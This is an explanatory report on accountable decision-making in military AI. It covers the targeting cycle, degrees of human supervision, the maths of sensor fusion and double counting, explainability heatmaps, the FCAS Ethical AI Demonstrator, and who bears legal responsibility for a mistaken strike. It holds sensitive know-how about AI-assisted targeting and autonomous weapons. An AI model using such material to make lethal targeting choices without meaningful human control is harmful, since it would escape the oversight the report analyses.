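# Accountable decision-making in military AI systems that combine sensing, autonomy and human authority

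## What makes a military decision taken with AI accountable?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine data from sensors and databases, to propose targets and courses of action, and to carry out some tasks without a human approving each step. Commanders keep the authority to use force, at least formally. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) maintains in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that humans, never machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on force. Few governments dispute this principle, but it is hard to apply because many people and programs now contribute to a strike before anyone gives the order.

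A military decision taken with AI combines sensing, autonomous functions and command authority. For example, an infantry company is guarding a bridge. A ground radar picks up a vehicle eight kilometres away, a drone films a truck on the same road, and an intelligence database lists trucks of that model as rocket launchers. Software combines the three sources into one symbol on the captain's map, "probable launcher". Combining data from several sensors and databases into one estimate of what is where is called sensor fusion. Meanwhile, the drone adjusts its own flight path to keep the truck in view. This tracking is an autonomous function because nobody approves each turn. The captain holds command authority, the legal and organisational power to give military orders. The brigade commander has allowed her to call artillery fire on launchers, but not within 500 metres of houses. She looks at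 the symbol and orders fire.

If the truck turns out to have carried drainpipes, an investigator needs to be able to tell whether the fault lay in the radar, an old database entry, the fusion software, a drone that switched to a different truck at a junction, or the captain's haste.

### The targeting cycle

The captain's order comes late in the targeting cycle, which runs from setting objectives through finding, checking and approving targets to striking them and assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both divide the cycle into six phases. The American edition may be out of date. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian outlet's summary of Bloomberg reporting, the Pentagon has since revised its targeting doctrine and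 foresees a larger role for AI.

In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and limits. In NATO, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets, and the operation plan records who may approve a strike. AI has little role in this phase so far. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge that using AI to set operational aims is more an aspiration than a fact, although war games that use AI may influence those aims indirectly.

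The best-known AI systems work in the second phase, target development. Analysts identify a possible target, locate it and describe what it does for the enemy. Staff then make two checks. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate. NATO leaves vetting to its member states but runs a similar check of its own, called "quality control". Validation tests whether the target fits the commander's aims and complies with the law. At NATO, a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff validates targets, and the commander or a delegate chairs it. Validated targets go on a target list, and protected places go on a no-strike list.

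*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli systems for this phase. Lavender gives each person in a database a risk score, using phone and messaging patterns, social media links and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Israel maintains that a human approves every strike. Even if one does, a ranking like this steers which candidates the analysts look at first, before any board meets.

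In the third phase, planners match each target with a means of attack and estimate the likely harm to civilians. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition, and proposals to use AI to improve estimates of civilian harm. In the fourth phase, the commander decides which targets to approve and in what order. This is the first decision in the process that someone is responsible for, because the staff has only made proposals until then. At NATO, the approved list is a formal order to subordinate commands.

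In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the strikes. Software can help them follow a target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?", for example, reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase. In the sixth phase, staff assess the damage, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to strike again. AI can contribute to these assessments and to the reports that follow.

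Both doctrines separate deliberate targeting, for known targets against which staff have planned an action, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up in the current period of operations, usually the current 24 hours. The truck in the captain's case was a dynamic target. The law requires her to take the same care as a validation board, but she has only minutes, and most of the evidence has been reduced to a symbol and two words.

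Tools also move between phases. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) recounts how the American Project Maven began as software for analysing video, until its operators experimented with it and turned it to targeting. Its successor is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that this system was a key part of the fast targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. A commander would have learned little about the targeting tool from a legal review of the video tool.

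### Three rules that every strike must meet

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, sets three basic rules for attacks.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

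Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule concerns what the commander could expect at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. NATO uses a standard American method to estimate this harm, but its doctrine explicitly requires the commander to still judge whether the attack is proportionate.

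Under the rule of precautions in attack, those who plan and decide on attacks must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Each rule depends on information, and in the captain's case software supplied most of it. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time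 as an excuse for failing to verify them.

Allies disagree about how to treat an object when its military use is in doubt. NATO's text presumes that, in such cases, an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption. Two allied officers with the same information could therefore reach different conclusions, each correct under their own government's reading, and whoever configures shared targeting software has to choose between the two readings.

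### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the Pentagon's categories to define three phrases that describe how closely a person supervises a weapon. A human is in the loop if the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch, so being in the loop means only that a human chooses the target. A human is on the loop if the weapon can select and engage targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

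The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a more precise standard than "human in the loop". CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the directive's earlier version, that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service explains that the requirement is for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not for manual control of it, and that what counts as appropriate varies with the weapon and the setting.

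A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who decides. Its uses go well beyond strikes, and a report published by the ICRC includes decisions about whom to detain and for how long. Blanchard and Bruun locate the main difference between these systems and autonomous weapons in the path to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

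In practice, the line between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is blurred. The American Patriot air defence system uses the same hardware in its manual mode, in which an operator fires, and its "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Some experimental programmes connect recommendation software directly to fire control, so that the software can point the weapon for the operator. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision support system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon if operators approve its recommendations without scrutiny. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) rejects the common assumption that such systems are benign aids. Its case study relies on reports about a single army, but the reported functions (identifying, selecting and nominating targets) are central to the targeting cycle.

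Whether a system is labelled a weapon system matters because Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for widening the definition to any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions without a wholesale rewrite, and complained that people routinely confuse the existing categories. CSIS has the stronger argument about where the choice of target now happens, but its definition would still miss software that only makes recommendations, no matter how heavily a tired officer relies on it.

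### Accountability and its neighbours

Several words sit close to accountability, and people often use them interchangeably. The truck shows how they differ.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A person's tie to an outcome through office, choice or fault | The captain had charge of the bridge and chose to fire |
| Accountability | The duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision and bear its consequences | Her commander can demand her reasons and relieve her of command |
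| Liability | Legal consequences, such as punishment or compensation | A court may convict her, or her state may have to pay |
| Attribution | Establishing which person made or authorised a given decision | The radio log shows that the order was hers |
| Traceability | The possibility of reconstructing what data, software, rules and people produced a decision | An investigator can recover the radar track, the database entry and the software version |

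A decision can be attributable to a person without being open to meaningful review. Suppose a colonel signs the approval for a strike on a warehouse. Two months later, the supplier has updated the software, new entries have overwritten the old ones in the database, and nobody has saved what was on the screen. The signature still shows who approved the strike, but the colonel can say only that the system rated the warehouse highly, and no one can test whether it was reasonable to rely on that rating.

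An investigator can replay an entire decision from its log and still not know whom to question. For example, the log might preserve every sensor reading, model version and confidence score to the millisecond, but end with "approved: operations cell", entered from a login that six people on that shift shared.

The second failure happens easily when many people share the work. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, three to six people take part when a single small drone hits a target: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software adds designers and testers who work far from the front. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem", and the law has several doctrines for dividing responsibility among the people involved. NATO's doctrine places responsibility for obeying the law "at all levels",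 which is legally correct but doesn't help an investigator identify who was responsible. Its provision for target engagement authority, the power to approve a strike, is more useful. A commander who receives this authority may delegate it further only if the grant permits it, and the operation plan lists who holds it.

NATO also requires formal records of the decision-making process and of any advice given, especially in the second and fourth phases. This emphasis suits a board that meets around a table better than it suits the captain, whose decision falls in the fifth phase.

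### Coherence, and three tests

Names and records are not enough to make a decision accountable if the parts of a force work from different versions of events. The force also needs coherence, which means that the data, the commander's intent, the applicable rules and the actions taken agree across all its parts. NATO's targeting principles include coherence in a narrower sense, requiring all targeting work to follow the political council's direction to keep focus and avoid duplication.

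The wider sense belongs here because people cannot answer for a decision whose parts contradict one another. Suppose the brigade had opened the captain's road to refugees that morning, and the change appeared on the brigade's map but never on hers. Afterwards she points to her screen, the gunners point to her order, and the brigade staff point to the message they sent. All of them are telling the truth. It would be unfair to blame the captain, but if nobody is blamed, no one answers for the deaths.

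CSIS reports that the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026, as the effective backbone of its plan to link the services' sensors and weapons, while the Army, Navy and Air Force went on building their own systems on top of it or beside it. CSIS objects that this patchwork slows the force down. It also matters for accountability, because connected systems can hold different versions of the same rule, a risk large forces run every day. Even systems that agree can lead to a strike on the wrong building if the same wrong database entry is copied to every screen.

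Any proposal for making these decisions accountable therefore has to pass three tests:

1. Is the decision coherent? The data, the commander's intent, the rules in force and the action have to agree at the moment of the order, and someone has to notice when they do not.
2. Can it be reconstructed? An investigator who was not there must be able to recover what the decider saw, which software and rules produced it, and what advice came with it.
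3. Does it lead to a named person? That person needs the authority to say yes and a real chance to say no, with enough understanding of the system and influence over it to be fairly held to the answer, which is the core of what diplomats call meaningful human control.

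## How do sensor data become a recommendation to a commander?

A label such as "probable launcher" on a captain's map results from a chain of calculations, each of which passes on less information than it received. In *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems* (2020), Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at the German defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, sorts this information into five levels. The lowest two contain raw signals and the results of processing them. The upper three cover individual objects, the situation those objects form together, and the mission, including the person who has to act. A commander usually sees only the upper levels.

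### From an echo to a track

Detection comes first. A radar receives echoes from hills, rain and fences as well as from vehicles, so the software reports only signals above a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the software detects more vehicles but also produces more false alarms. They set it on the assumption that the background in the field resembles the background in their test data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists speckle noise, objects that hide one another, changes of pose and jamming as conditions a system has to withstand. Signals below the threshold are not passed on, so a road with a faint echo on it looks the same as an empty road on the captain's map.

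The next step, association, determines which reports concern the same object. Suppose the radar and the drone each report a truck, at positions 80 metres apart. If the radar is typically off by 60 metres and the drone by 20, their combined error is √(60² + 20²), or about 63 metres, so software would normally attribute the gap to measurement error. But two trucks driving 80 metres apart would produce the same data. Some programs keep both hypotheses until later reports favour one, but a map with a single symbol shows only the more likely one.

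Koch describes a harder case, in which a radiation sensor in a railway station detects that someone is carrying radioactive material but not who. Cameras track everyone in the crowd, and the software attributes the readings to the person whose path fits them.

Tracking joins the reports into a path. A typical tracker predicts where the truck should be, compares the prediction with the new report and weights each by its reliability. If the prediction is uncertain by 30 metres and the report by 60, the report gets a weight of 30² / (30² + 60²) = 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the prediction towards the report. This works only if trucks move as the model expects, the errors are independent and the report belongs to this truck. If the tracker switches to another truck at a junction, the line on the screen continues just as smoothly, and the system seldom passes on the poorly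 fitting reports that would have revealed the switch.

### From a track to a label

Classification assigns the object to a category. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor manufacturer and a research institute, uses one model to detect ships and a second to classify them, so that each can specialise in one task. The second model gives a score to every class it has learned. Such scores usually add up to one, even when the ship belongs to none of those classes. A score is also not the probability that the label is correct. For example, perhaps only 70% of the objects that score 0.9 are labelled correctly, and only tests under similar conditions would reveal this.

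The score may be converted into a word before it reaches the map. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) cites the vocabulary of military reporting: "possibly" for less than 30%, "likely" for 30 to 90%, and "probable" for more than 90%. Scores of 0.31 and 0.89 would both appear as "likely". If the captain's map follows this scale, "probable launcher" means more than 90%, but she cannot see whether the remaining few per cent belong to an empty lorry or an ambulance.

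### Counting the same report twice

Software then combines the sensor reports with stored intelligence. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what one believed before the report came in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a report if the building is military, divided by its probability if the building is civilian.

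Suppose a building has a prior probability of 0.20 of being military, or odds of 1 to 4. An analyst who has watched drone footage reports military activity, and such a report is six times as likely for a military building as for a civilian one. A partner service then makes the same report, with the same strength. If the two reports are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 6 × 6 = 9, and the probability is 0.90. If the partner service merely repeated the analyst, its report adds no evidence, so the odds are 1/4 × 6 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.60. If a second copy arrived and all three reports were wrongly treated as independent, the computed probability would rise to 0.98, although the correct one would still be 0.60.

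Doubt about whether two sources are independent weakens their combined evidence almost as much as proof that one copied the other. Assume that each source reports "military" for 60% of military buildings and 10% of civilian ones, which gives the ratio of 6, and that there is an even chance that the second source copied the first. The two reports then multiply the odds by only about 8.7, giving a probability of 0.69. This is because a copied report repeats any mistake in the original, whereas two independent sources seldom make the same mistake about a civilian building.

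Engineers call this double counting "data incest", and Koch lists it among the causes of invalid situation pictures. It happens easily in a network. For example, a drone's report goes to the brigade, whose software merges it into a track and sends the track to the company. The company's software treats the track as a new source and sends back a version with higher confidence. The error occurs even though every computer has calculated correctly from the data it received. To prevent it, the software must either trace where each report came from, which is one use of provenance records, or combine reports by a cautious method that allows for overlap.

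The prior can mislead as badly as the reports. If 20 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are launchers, and software flags 90% of the launchers and 1% of the other vehicles, a flagged vehicle has only a 0.15 probability of being a launcher. The flag multiplies the odds by 90, but they started at 1 to 499.

### Old labels

Priors often come from a database, and its entries go out of date. If 5% of sites of some kind change use each year, a label that was correct when an analyst entered it has a probability of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, of still being correct seven years later. The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that the rate is constant and that no site returns to its earlier use.

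The danger appears when new evidence contradicts the label. Suppose a new drone report suggests civilian use, and such a report is six times as likely if the building is civilian as if it is military. Software that treats the old "military" label as 99% certain still gives a 94% probability that the building is military. Software that allows for the label's age starts at 70% and ends at 28%. If the map symbol has no date, the commander cannot tell which calculation produced it. Outdated records were also involved in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

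Classifiers also lose performance as they become outdated unless engineers keep retraining them, Koch said in a June 2026 interview with Jürgen Dickmann for a car-industry publication. He added that defence is short of the data needed for this. His institute therefore uses learned models for signals too complex to describe by hand, and explicit mathematics wherever experts can already write the process down.

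### From a target to a recommended strike

Nomination turns an object into a proposed target. A person or program has to check the object against the commander's aims and the rules in force. In one scenario from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, a chat assistant does this for the crew of a reconnaissance vehicle. When an enemy armoured vehicle stops beside a school, the assistant answers that it is not an eligible target. When an enemy convoy is crossing a bridge, which counts as protected infrastructure, the assistant replies that the convoy will become a target once it passes a certain coordinate. The answers depend on engineers having written a complete catalogue of vehicles, people and protected buildings beforehand, and on the map marking the school correctly.

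The crew also receives a one-word legal assessment, "eligible". Koch holds that nobody can currently translate the principle of proportionality into an algorithm. If that is correct, "eligible" can mean at most that no simpler rule is broken, and the assistant's answer leaves out proportionality, the hardest part of the legal question.

A simple method of ranking the nominated targets multiplies each target's military value by the probability that its label is right. Suppose the building from the example has a value of 10, and a radar site has a value of 8 and a probability of 0.9. The radar site scores 7.2. The building scores 6 at the correct probability of 0.60 and comes second, but at the double-counted 0.90 it scores 9 and comes first. The commander sees a list that shows neither the margin between the entries nor the fact that a staff officer or a supplier chose the values.

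Pairing matches targets with weapons. In the textbook version, called weapon-target assignment, software minimises the expected total value of the surviving targets. A target worth 10, attacked by two missiles that each have a 70% chance of destroying it, contributes 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to that total. The calculation assumes that the missiles fail independently and that the target is correctly labelled. It does not include civilian harm unless somebody adds it as a penalty or a limit. Only the best-scoring plan goes forward, even though another plan might have spared the house next door with a slightly lower chance of success.

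The last step is to display the result as a symbol, which has room for a position, a type and perhaps a confidence level. The commander may be able to click through to the sources, their dates and the other possible classifications if the designers kept them, but she cannot recover a signal that the detector discarded.

### Koch's programme for responsible fusion

Koch, at Fraunhofer FKIE, is trying to keep people in command of this chain as it speeds up. He distinguishes two kinds of machine assistance. Cognitive assistance helps people perceive the situation by fusing data from sensors, observers and databases into one picture. Volitive assistance helps them carry out their will by translating an overall decision into long sequences of commands to sensors, aircraft and weapons. The captain receives cognitive assistance when software combines the radar data and the drone film to show a single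 truck. She receives volitive assistance when she orders the drone to follow the truck and an autopilot works out every turn.

Two further functions are meant to check these. Reflective assistance examines whether the picture is reliable, and normative assistance examines whether an action complies with the rules of engagement, the mission's orders on when and how to use force. Koch also calls for "artificial self-criticism", in which the machines detect and compensate for their own faults, including double counting, objects that exist only in the software, blind spots and sensors that an enemy has taken over.

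In the essay *Information Fusion for Defence*, Koch (2024) sets engineers three tasks:

1. Design fusion and decision support so that people can cope with every situation, mentally and psychologically.
2. Find technical design principles that make it easier to use AI responsibly in command and in teams of crewed and uncrewed systems.
3. Guarantee that human decision-makers keep full superiority in information, in decision-making and in carrying decisions out.

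The 2020 paper posed only the first two, as questions. The third is the most ambitious, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where Koch writes that full explainability seems to be a promise nobody can keep. He also accepts that in some circumstances combat decisions must be automatic, with people taking responsibility in advance for the design and the decision to deploy, and an operator able to overrule the machine on the spot. That operator can reject the machine's picture of the situation but cannot fully examine it. Her veto may be worth having, but it is much less than full information superiority.

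### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

Koch's group tested the ideas on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish project to develop a new fighter, accompanying drones and a "combat cloud" that links them. The FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator was meant to let pilots and staff experience AI in a simulated targeting cycle. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* said the first tangible results were due by the end of 2021.

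In the design that Koch published in 2022, the user would play the operator of a drone's sensors and search for enemy air defences under realistic stress, once with AI and once without it. For any object, the user could call up a magnified image with the decisive features highlighted, see which sensor had "tipped the scales" towards a hostile classification and the confidence level for each type of sensor, and check the rules of engagement. These functions would have given the operator back much of the information that is lost between the sensors and the recommendation.

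*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes what the team had built a year later. In the scenario, a drone flies ahead of the main force, over ground where military vehicles stand among civilian infrastructure. The synthetic video comes from an Airbus system for training pilots. Airbus software marks possible air defence vehicles in the video, and a heatmap beside it highlights the parts of the image that mattered most for each detection. The user confirms the detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. This version uses a single video, so it cannot be used to examine which of several sensors was decisive.

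The program records users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no results from them, so the paper doesn't show how often people accepted a false detection or whether the heatmap changed anyone's answer. It does show that such an interface is feasible, and it gives officers and ethicists a concrete example to debate.

Koch (2024) draws its findings from discussions in the project. According to these findings, the situation picture has to include its own limitations, and software should check instantly which options are lawful, warn soldiers who choose an unlawful one, and present the likely consequences of each option with their uncertainties. By then the project had examined only how users observe a situation and make sense of it, not how they decide and act. Koch nevertheless concludes that engineers can create the technical conditions for responsible use of partly and fully automated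 drones. The published work on the demonstrator is not enough to support that conclusion, because the project had not yet studied how users decide to use force.

The project's discussion group recorded two further difficulties. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) list members' questions, including whether an AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it. According to the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol*, operators want as much relief as possible and want to trust that the software works and is certified. A dialogue that invites them to question every detection conflicts with both wishes.

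The programme around the demonstrator broke up in June 2026, when Germany and France gave up the joint fighter after months of deadlock, as Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. A German official quoted in Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* said that the "nervous system" connecting aircraft and drones would continue as a European project. This part contains the fusion, so Koch's questions still apply. It is less clear whether the demonstrator will continue. Koch did not mention it in the interview with Dickmann that month, although he called for traceable training data and for people who are accountable for them. Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS* describes the institute's related study of one interface through which an operator could control many uncrewed systems. The study gathered requirements in 2024 and produced a mixed-reality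 concept in 2025.

### What a heatmap can tell the user

The demonstrator's heatmaps come from LIME, which alters parts of the image, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. The hottest regions are those whose removal lowers the score most. RISE, a related method, lays many random masks over the image and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the score high. Both methods treat the classifier as a black box, so they can be used when a supplier keeps its internals secret.

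In a scenario from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, a submarine officer views a whaling ship through a periscope camera. The classifier gives 28% to "training ship", a civilian label, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. The display warns the officer that the result is ambiguous and offers a heatmap for each label, generated with RISE. The heatmaps show that the ship's rigging drove the civilian score and an object at the bow drove the military one. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

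The heatmap helped by showing the officer where to look, but it could not identify the harpoon. A deck gun in the same place might have produced much the same hot spot, and only someone who knows what a harpoon looks like could tell the difference. Neither of the leading labels was right. If the scores add up to one, more than half of the total went to classes that the two-way display left out. The white paper suggests that the model's training data included no whalers.

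In the second scenario, an airborne sensor watches several square kilometres around a military camp. Objects appear so small in its images that the software detects them by their movement and can only guess their type from their size. It reports a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people to the east. Bar charts show how much speed, direction and numbers contributed to the threat assessment. For the people's behaviour, "playing" and "running" score about the same, and "digging" scores somewhat lower. The officer turns two cameras on them. The people are children at play, and the system recommends asking the local police to lead them away. The vehicle is a truck carrying armed men, and it has turned towards the camp.

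A better picture settled both cases. The explanations gave modest but real help by showing the officers that they needed one. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB go further and conclude that such explanations let users understand the system's support and therefore take responsibility for decisions based on it. They base this conclusion on schematic screens and one specially chosen photograph, without a user trial.

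Engineers have stronger evidence that heatmaps help them, because a heatmap can expose a classifier that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Fraunhofer FHR's *Keeping an Eye on artificial Intelligence* describes a project in which networks meant to classify ships had analysed the water instead. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a system for finding casualties with drones, and heatmaps showed its developers that the model relied partly on the background when it recognised arm injuries. The developers could then look for the cause before anyone depended on the system, but an officer with a minute to decide has no time to investigate.

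She also cannot judge by eye whether the heatmap is accurate. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared explanation methods on breast scans. Most of the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but the researchers measured substantial differences in how much the highlighted regions drove the model's output. Those measurements also changed with how the researchers removed parts of the image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for aerial and satellite images, also warns against relying on visual inspection to verify them. A heatmap that highlights the truck may reassure the captain even if it misrepresents why the software called the truck a launcher.

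According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), users often want to know why the model chose one class over another, which most heatmap methods are not designed to answer. The submarine officer needed to know why the model chose "patrol boat" over "whaler", and had to work it out from two separate images. A heatmap also doesn't show her how close the call was. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) points out that LIME and similar methods guarantee nothing about the boundary at which the model would switch to another answer. It proposes to prove, for a given image, that changes to the important features, up to a certain size, cannot switch the result to one particular dangerous alternative. For a targeting system, the switch to test would be from civilian to military.

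Even a perfect heatmap would explain only the classifier. In the building example, each report might include an accurate image of what the analyst's software had recognised, but the probability would still be wrong because the system counted the same evidence twice. An explanation of that error would have to show that both reports came from the same film.

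## Who answers for a decision shaped by a machine and many people?

Suppose the truck did carry drainpipes, and the captain's artillery killed its driver. The drone footage was blurred and the database entry was old. She gave the order, but engineers, analysts, a supplier and the brigade staff all helped produce the "probable launcher" label she acted on.

Humans remain legally responsible because the law of armed conflict binds the people who use a system, not the system itself, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack must judge whether it is lawful. Software may inform that judgement, but the ICRC warns that someone who attacks solely because of its output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". The Pentagon's law of war manual, quoted in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*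 (Spadaro, 2023), likewise states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons and not on weapons.

The principle does not specify which human should answer for the driver's death, and the answer differs between criminal law, the law on commanders, the law on states and military discipline.

### The captain in a criminal court

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), criminalizes intentionally directing attacks at civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The captain did neither. She aimed at what she took for a launcher, and a mistake about the facts, even an unreasonable one, excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability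 Gaps* (Bo, 2025) discusses a similar example from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in which a soldier who attacks a vehicle, genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no crime.

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on attacks, sets a lower threshold. It treats wilful attacks on civilians as grave breaches, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilful" to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. A court using this standard could convict the captain if she knew that the software had mislabelled three lorries that week and fired without looking at the drone film. It could not convict her if she merely forgot to look, because that would be negligence rather than recklessness.

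The better an AI system's reputation, the harder it is for a prosecutor to show that relying on it was reckless, even when the system was wrong.

Bo expects courts to shift their focus from what the accused intended to which risks a user or developer could foresee and understand. She also expects more charges for omissions, such as a failure to supervise, because humans' role is increasingly to supervise. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as the user's act, and about when a programmer or a legal reviewer could be guilty. If the model is opaque, a court may be unable to establish what caused the error. When Bo made these forecasts, no prosecutor had yet brought a war crimes case over an AI-enabled targeting system.

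### The captain's superiors

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally responsible for crimes that their subordinates committed and they failed to prevent or punish. Spadaro sets out its three elements:

1. The accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime and had effective control over that person.
2. The accused knew of the crime or, in the ICC's version for military commanders, should have known.
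3. The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to punish it.

"Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so some lawyers have proposed treating an autonomous weapon as a commander's subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias, whose argument Spadaro examines, point out that a commander can withdraw such a weapon, replace it, or confine it to an area and a period, much as with troops. They argue that the weapon need only carry out the forbidden act, without a guilty mind, because a superior can be responsible even when a subordinate has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity.

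Spadaro rejects both steps. Commanders withdraw and confine every kind of weapon, including cannons, but this does not make the weapons subordinates. The ICC defines effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities, and a commander can neither discipline a program nor send it to a prosecutor. Excuses are also exceptions for beings who could normally form intent, which a machine never can. Spadaro's reasoning applies even more clearly to software that only draws a symbol on a map.

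The captain, on the other hand, is a subordinate. If she had knowingly shelled civilians and the brigade commander had ignored it, the doctrine would apply, with or without AI. But it requires an underlying crime, and her honest mistake was not one. The brigade commander is therefore not liable under this doctrine, even if the commander knew that the software was unreliable. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly for deciding to issue the software.

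### The state and the service

State responsibility avoids the problem of proving a guilty mind. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) bases this responsibility on Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which the conduct of a state organ counts as the conduct of the state. Armed forces are state organs, so their conduct counts as the state's whether a gunner or a program performed the last step. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts widely rely on them.

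A claimant still has to show a breach. If the army did everything feasible to verify the target, the strike may have been a lawful mistake, and the driver's family may have no legal claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm when no individual is guilty. Secrecy is another obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state could hold all the evidence needed to attribute an operation under international law yet disclose none of it at home.

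Military discipline has the lowest threshold. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship is in a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command because commanders answer for whether they have built a crew that acts responsibly without them. By the same logic, an army could relieve the infantry captain for failing to look at the film, and the brigade commander for never training the captain's company on the software. The weakness of discipline is that the service judges its own people. It can end a captain's career while taking no action against the office that bought the software, and the driver's family has little say.

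### Which treaties apply

The rules a court could use also depend on whose forces fired.

| State | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Germany, United Kingdom | Party | Party |
| Ukraine | Party | Party since 2025 |
| China | Party | Never signed |
| Russia | Party | Signed, later withdrew its signature |
| United States | Signed, never ratified | Signed, later declared that it would not join |
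| Israel | Never signed | Signed, later declared that it would not join |
| Iran | Signed, never ratified | Signed, never ratified |

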